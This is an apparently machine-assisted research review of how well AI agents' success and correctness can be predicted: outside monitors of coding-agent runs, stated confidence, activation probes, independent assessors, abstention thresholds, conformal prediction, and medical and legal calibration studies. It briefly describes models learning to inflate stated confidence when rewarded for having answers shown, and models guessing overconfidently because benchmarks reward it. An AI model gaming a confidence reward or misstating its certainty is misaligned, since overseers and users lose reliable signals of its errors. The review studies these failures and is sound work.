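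In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents, with many attempts at the same bugs. They trained several outside monitors to predict success from the first part of each run. When they compared only successful and failed attempts at the same bug, which removes differences in difficulty between bugs, the AUROC after 20,000 tokens was about 0.50, no better than guessing. By then, the agents had run tests in 88% of the runs in the main dataset and edited code in a third. A small language model trained specifically to tell such attempts apart did no better than simple counts of the agent's actions.

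In contrast, the agent's success rate on other attempts at the same bug predicted results with an AUROC of 0.97 across all bugs. That rate isn't available for a new bug, but the result shows how much an agent's success depends on the task. Even at 60,000 tokens, the AUROC for attempts at the same bug had risen only to 0.56, and just 23% of the runs were still going.

The signal was too weak to justify stopping attempts early. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated a limit of 75,000 tokens per bug and a monitor that restarted the lower-scoring half of runs after 20,000 tokens. For one agent, restarting these runs solved 20.7% of the bugs, compared with 28.7% when every run continued. Restarting threw away the work already done and left fewer tokens for the new attempt. Continuing was better for all four combinations of model and agent software.

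These monitors used only the text of the runs, so an agent's own confidence might still help predict failure. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at each step. Like Damani and colleagues' RLCR, the training penalised the squared error of the stated confidence, but it measured that error against the eventual result of the whole attempt. On recorded attempts, training raised AUROC from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld (text adventures) and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop (online shopping).

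But a formula that used only the step number and output length scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the trained confidence in two of the three environments. This is probably because failed attempts run longer, so reaching a late step already suggests failure. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that could be predicted from step number and output length, the remainder still scored 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so the model had also learned something else.

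Further training on live attempts showed that the model could recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. So for both outside monitors and trained self-assessment, the useful information is mostly about the task and is available near the start.

### Outside predictors and the missing comparison

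If success depends mostly on the task, an assessor should be able to predict whether an agent will succeed before the agent starts. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) builds such an assessor from a method used to score school exams. It gives each agent an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and estimates the chance of success as 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)). An agent whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 has an estimated 73% chance. An agent's ability is the sum of one number for its language model and one for the software that lets the model use tools. For a new task, the assessor predicts d from a description of the task.

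On new tasks, the assessor had an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.763 on SWE-bench Pro. These figures are higher than it could achieve in practice, because its description of each task included the correct solution and the tests. With only the text of the problem, it scored 0.786 and 0.718. After training on three other benchmarks, it scored between 0.667 and 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro, even with the solutions. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also finds that fixed features of a task can predict success, but these features include the correct code change.

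Activations can add information about success once an agent has acted. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three open coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of task. In all nine model-task combinations, one of its two activation methods had the best AUROC, between 0.704 and 0.842. The method from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), which uses features of the whole run such as changes in the agent's confidence, scored between 0.575 and 0.800. Both approaches used the completed run, so neither predicted success in advance.

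Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to solve GSM8K problems with a calculator and to answer a series of related questions about a text (CoQA), then compared ways of detecting mistakes after each step.

| Predictor | GSM8K | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.546 | 0.624 |
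| GPT-4.1-mini, without training | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Predictor trained on the agent's activations | 0.750 | 0.919 |
| Separate model trained on correctness labels | 0.907 | 0.952 |

The separate model did better on both tasks. It started from the same Llama model as the agent, so its advantage probably came from its training rather than greater knowledge. It also evaluated each step after seeing it, so it was a verifier rather than an assessor.

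None of these studies compares a frontier agent's own forecasts with those of an assessor trained on that agent's record, using the same tasks. Two of them use SWE-bench Pro, but the assessor's score of 0.718 from the problem text is not directly comparable with the 0.53 to 0.64 that agents scored when forecasting in advance. Ge and colleagues pooled results from many agents, so their assessor's score also reflects how well it separated strong agents from weak ones. In their test, a predictor using only each agent's average success rate scored 0.656, but it would score exactly 0.5 on a single agent. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are also no longer the newest, so even a fair comparison on those agents might not hold for current ones.

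## Whether self-assessment can decide when to abstain in high-stakes use

A forecast of success leads to a decision only once someone sets a cut-off for accepting answers, and the right cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose accepting a right answer gains G, accepting a wrong one loses L, and abstaining costs nothing. Without the cost of running the model, the rule that Zhou and colleagues used with their assessor is then to accept an answer only if its probability p of being right satisfies

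p > L / (L + G).

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules for when to abstain to a 1970 paper in which Chow weighed the harm from errors against the harm from declining to classify. Suppose a right answer gains G, a wrong answer loses L, and abstaining counts as zero. If G and L are equal, a system should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If G is 1 and L is 99, as might be reasonable for a drug dose, it should accept only answers with more than a 99% chance of being right.

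Overconfidence does much more harm when the stakes are high. Suppose a correct answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses L, and a model gives some answers a confidence just above 0.99 when only 90% of them are right. If L = 99, each of these answers that the system accepts loses 9 on average, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9. If L = 1, each gains 0.8 on average. In the contract experiment, where a success and a failure counted equally, GPT-4.1 was overconfident but still roughly broke even.

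A threshold of 0.99 also requires a fine scale, which stated confidence often lacks. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* notes that models typically state a confidence between 80 and 100, often in steps of 5. On that scale, only answers rated 100 pass, and if too many of those are wrong, the threshold can't be raised any further.

Abstaining usually causes a loss too, such as a lawyer's time. If that loss is A, the threshold falls to (L − A) / (L + G), so with L = 99, G = 1 and A = 10 it is 0.89. These losses are hard to measure. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) knew of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong legal citation is than an unnecessary review, and tried ratios of 1, 5 and 10. No predictor can supply this ratio, so whoever is responsible for the system has to choose it.

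### What makes a check independent

A model's confidence can fail on the same questions as its answers, which is a reason not to let it decide which answers to accept. A separate check is safer if it fails on different questions. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. The share accepted by both is 0.5% if their errors are unrelated, but 5% if their errors overlap as much as possible.

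Nuclear engineers call the underlying problem common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together for a shared reason. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance to its staff on reviewing digital control systems for this risk. Backup systems may be vulnerable if they share a design or requirements, run copies of the same software, or depend on each other in ways nobody has identified. Federal design criteria also require limits on the connections between the systems that run a reactor and those that protect it. A model's stated confidence would do badly by this standard, because the same model produces both the answer and the warning about it.

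A predictor of correctness is fully independent of the target model if it learns from different data and shares no weights with the target, the target gets no reward for a high score, and someone with no stake in the result chooses the test questions and grades the answers. Any predictor can meet the last condition, but predictors differ on the other three.

| Predictor | Different training data | No shared weights | No reward from the score |
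|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | No | Depends on training |
| Activation probe | No | No | Depends on training |
| Second model | Partly | Yes, unless built from the same model | Depends on training |
| Assessor using only the question | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

A probe has a few weights of its own and is trained on correctness labels, but its only input is the target model's activations. If the model has learned a falsehood, its activations will reflect that falsehood. A second model has its own weights, but most models learn from much of the same public text, which may be one reason they often make the same mistakes.

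An assessor that uses only the question is the most independent, because the target model's answer cannot affect its score. However, an assessor can still inherit mistakes if a similar model graded its training labels, the kind of hidden dependency the NRC warns about.

Including a model's stated confidence in its training reward is risky if the reward rises with confidence alone. For example, if a company shows users only answers with confidence above 0.9 and then trains the model to get more answers shown, the easiest way for the model to succeed may be to raise its stated confidence. RLCR avoids this because its reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the real chance of being right.

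An independent check can still be inaccurate. A coin toss is fully independent of a language model but useless as a check, and many of PredictaBoard's assessors were not much better. The comparison with reactors also has limits. The NRC says traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely common-cause failures are, so reviewers look at their consequences instead. Language models make mistakes often enough for researchers to count them, so a company can measure how often the model and its check fail together instead of relying on an argument about the check's design.

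### Why training may teach a model to guess

A model that can recognise its own uncertainty may still learn to guess rather than abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

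Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 with no errors if it abstains on the other 40, and an average of 64 with 36 errors if it guesses. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will keep the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only WildBench could give any credit for admitting ignorance.

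Their remedy is to put the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t / (1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the decision rule from the start of the section with G = 1 and L = t / (1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

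The same researchers later tested stated penalties on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but still answered far too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. These scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

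The models therefore responded to the stakes but misjudged their chances of being correct. Kumaran and colleagues also told models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if the rating fell below a given threshold. The models could follow this instruction, and their confidence guided their choices as the threshold changed. A model can follow such an instruction perfectly and still give too many wrong answers if its ratings are too high.

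Kalai and colleagues improved models' scores by using a fixed rule to decide when to abstain, based entirely on the model's own outputs. They had each model answer twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers were consistent, and counted the question as an abstention if they were not. With a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped all four models at the higher penalties.

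### Training abstention or setting it from outside

Developers can also train a model to abstain by rewarding "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. Alternatively, developers can have the model answer every question and show only the answers that meet a confidence threshold.

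Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, explain why researchers often compare the two approaches unfairly. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared error rates with each model answering the same share of questions.

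One study tested TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions. The method trains a model by giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When both answered the same share of questions, TruthRL made fewer errors than the original model with a threshold, mainly because its training had also made the answers more accurate. About 84.3% of the answers that TruthRL withheld would have been wrong without it. The figure was similar, 84.6%, for a threshold based on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, but only 59.5% for a threshold on simple token probabilities.

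Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, this method's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, but a more practical benefit is that a hospital can make an outside threshold stricter without retraining the model. TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* reports that changing the reward directly controls the trade-off, so the reward's effect may depend on the training method.

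Training models for accuracy often weakened their own confidence signals, though refitting the probe recovered most of what was lost. Any threshold for abstaining therefore needs retesting after such training.

### Testing the score instead of trusting its source

Supporters of self-assessment have a strong reply to the argument from independence. A threshold can be valid whatever the source of the score, as long as someone tests it on fresh questions with known answers. If 99.5% of answers rated above 0.97 are right in a large, representative test, it doesn't matter whether the rating came from an assessor or the model. This test requires only one of the four conditions for independence, honest validation.

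Showing that an error rate is low requires a large test. If a system's true error rate among accepted answers is 1%, the chance that n accepted answers contain no errors is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A company therefore needs about 300 accepted answers with no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Allowing for one error raises the number to 473, and allowing for two raises it to 628. The company has to choose the test size in advance, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

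A system that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error, and one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. Abstention makes the test longer but adds little grading. If the system accepts 20% of questions, the company has to run about 1,500 questions but grade only the 299 accepted answers.

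The company must also choose the threshold before the final test. If it tries many thresholds on the same answers and keeps one that happened to produce no errors, the result is partly luck. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a safer procedure of choosing the thresholds on one set of questions, freezing them, and then calculating an upper bound on the error rate from a separate set. Even with loose limits of 15% and 50% on two kinds of error, a threshold on answer confidence alone passed for only three of five small models.

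### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can also get a guarantee from an untrustworthy score. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, instead of accepting or rejecting one answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used it on medical exam questions with a target probability of 90%.

One study scored each option as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to it. On 30% of the questions, it found the cut-off below which about 90% of the correct options scored. On the remaining 70%, it kept every option that scored below that cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 0.85 and a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the first two score 0.30 and 0.80, so only those two are kept. The system could answer when only one option remains and abstain when there are more.

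The 90% guarantee applies to all the questions, not to the accepted answers. Suppose 60% of the questions end up with a single option, and those answers are accepted. The right option can be missing for 10% of all questions, and all of those could be among the accepted 60%, so the error rate among accepted answers could be as high as 10/60, or 16.7%. A doctor who sees only accepted answers needs a guarantee on that error rate, which the test with 299 answers provides.

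Machcha and colleagues found that the size of the set was a useful signal for when to abstain. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain if left to decide for themselves. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped much more than removing key details from the questions did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little.

### When new cases differ from the test

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the new questions and the test questions are drawn at random from the same pool. If the mix of questions changes, the guarantee can fail even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gets 0.5% of accepted answers wrong for common drugs and 20% wrong for rare ones. If 2% of the accepted answers in the test are about rare drugs, the overall error rate is 0.89%, which meets a 1% target. At a specialist clinic where 20% of accepted answers are about rare drugs, the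 error rate is 4.4%.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, found large differences in calibration between medical specialties. They asked six models 100 exam questions in each of 20 specialties and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. The study did not control for question difficulty or style, which may explain some of the difference.

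A hospital could test each specialty separately, but 100 questions per specialty would be too few to show an error rate below 1%. Even with no errors among 100 accepted answers, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. Showing a rate below 1% in each of 20 specialties would take at least 299 accepted answers per specialty, or 5,980 in total, without an error.

The format of a question matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions written and reviewed for the study. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on written answers. The two measures are not directly comparable, but an abstention threshold that works on multiple-choice questions is not safe to use for written legal advice without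 a separate test on written answers.

An external assessor's independence from the model is useful for new kinds of questions, because the model may lack the knowledge to answer them and still be just as confident. But the assessor's guarantee also stops holding on such questions, so a company has to keep grading a random sample of accepted answers, whichever predictor it uses.

Researchers can find some errors without grading answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two checkers about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. In an example with 100 pairs, both checkers accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The contradictions reveal those 6 shared errors, but the other 4 are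 indistinguishable from correct agreement. After correcting for models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that the method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written verdicts. The method can therefore show that a system has a problem, but a lack of contradictions does not show that the system is safe.

### Confidence thresholds in medicine

Models' stated confidence has been a poor basis for abstention in several medical tests. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese national nursing exam, gives enough detail to calculate what would happen if a system accepted only answers with a confidence score of at least 8.

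| Model | Coverage | Error among accepted answers | Error without abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 93.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 97.9% | 28.9% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.9% | 14.2% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 98.7% | 12.8% | 13.5% |

The threshold rejected so few answers that it lowered the error rate by at most about two percentage points. GPT-4o gave high confidence to 67 of its 71 wrong answers.

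These models are old, and Boie and colleagues found better calibration in some newer ones. Calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy of the six models but ranked fifth for calibration, so accuracy was not a reliable guide to calibration. An average calibration error of 0.06 is good for many purposes, but at a threshold of 0.99 even a much smaller error could turn a gain into a loss.

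A model's confidence in its predictions about real patients had a similar weakness. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compares how well a language model and two intensive care specialists predicted which patients with one kind of brain bleed would later lose blood supply to part of the brain. The model's average confidence was about 74 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. About a quarter of its predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong.

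The model was nevertheless less likely than the specialists to give false reassurance, which means rating a patient who later had the complication as low risk. Its false-reassurance rate fell from 11.7% in the first phase to 3.3% in the last, while the specialists' rates ranged from 11.7% to 23.3%. But the model was more cautious overall and no better at telling which patients were safe. It rated only 21.8% of cases as low risk, compared with about 40% for the specialists, and it also gave that rating less often to patients who stayed well.

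None of these medical studies compares a model's confidence with an external assessor's on the same answers. They show that stated confidence can be a poor predictor of correctness, but not that an assessor would have predicted it better.

### An outside check on legal citations

Demir's legal study comes closer to comparing the two approaches, because it tests both a model's own decision to abstain and a separate model's judgement. It uses the 5,314 test passages from CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five statements describes what that case decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case.

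Six ordinary language models and four "decision models" each chose an option or abstained. Decision models are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the right statement was not among the options, the ordinary models still chose a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time, and the decision models did so 30% to 61% of the time, so a model designed to give probabilities was not always more cautious. In one case about a remedy on appeal, all six ordinary models, which came from five companies, chose the same wrong statement, while three of the four decision models abstained.

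TypeSafe's Jev was the most cautious decision model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best ordinary model. Demir's error rates can be used to estimate both models' coverage and the share of their accepted answers that had to be wrong because no correct option was available.

| | Jev | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a statement when none was right | 30.1% | 37.8% |
| Abstained when the right one was there | 26.2% | Under 8% |
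| Coverage | 60% | 75% to 80% |
| Accepted answers with no right option | 16% | 15% to 16% |

Jev made fewer of these mistakes but also gave fewer answers, so they made up about the same share of what it accepted. The table leaves out mistakes on passages where the right statement was available, and the share would change if right statements were missing more or less often than in Demir's test. Still, a low number of wrong citations does not by itself show that a model is better at deciding when to abstain. Comparing the models at the same coverage, as Zhang and colleagues did, would be a clearer test. Users can at least choose a different threshold for Jev's probabilities.

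Demir halved the number of wrong citations, compared with relying on Gemini's own decision, by accepting Gemini's answer only if a decision model chose the same option. A person had to review the other answers, some of which were right, so this took more work. The result supports getting a second opinion from a model that reads the same passage, but it is not evidence for an assessor that predicts success from past results.

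Demir also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to match Jev's probabilities without correctness labels. Qwen became well calibrated and learned to abstain much as Jev did. A model can therefore learn useful confidence estimates from an outside source, but Qwen would be a poor independent check on Jev because it probably learned some of Jev's mistakes.

### What official rules require

Official rules on AI in medicine and law mostly make people responsible for checking its output. Boie and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. They suggest that well-calibrated confidence scores could be used to send uncertain answers to a person for review.

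AI mistakes are a more immediate problem for courts. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone cited a real authority for a claim it did not support, an error that a search for invented case names would miss. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address false output, and its State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a court filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings are not fabricated.

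As Demir describes them, the proposals in California and Texas make no exception for high-confidence answers. A lawyer could use a confidence score to decide which citations to check first, but would still have to check the others.
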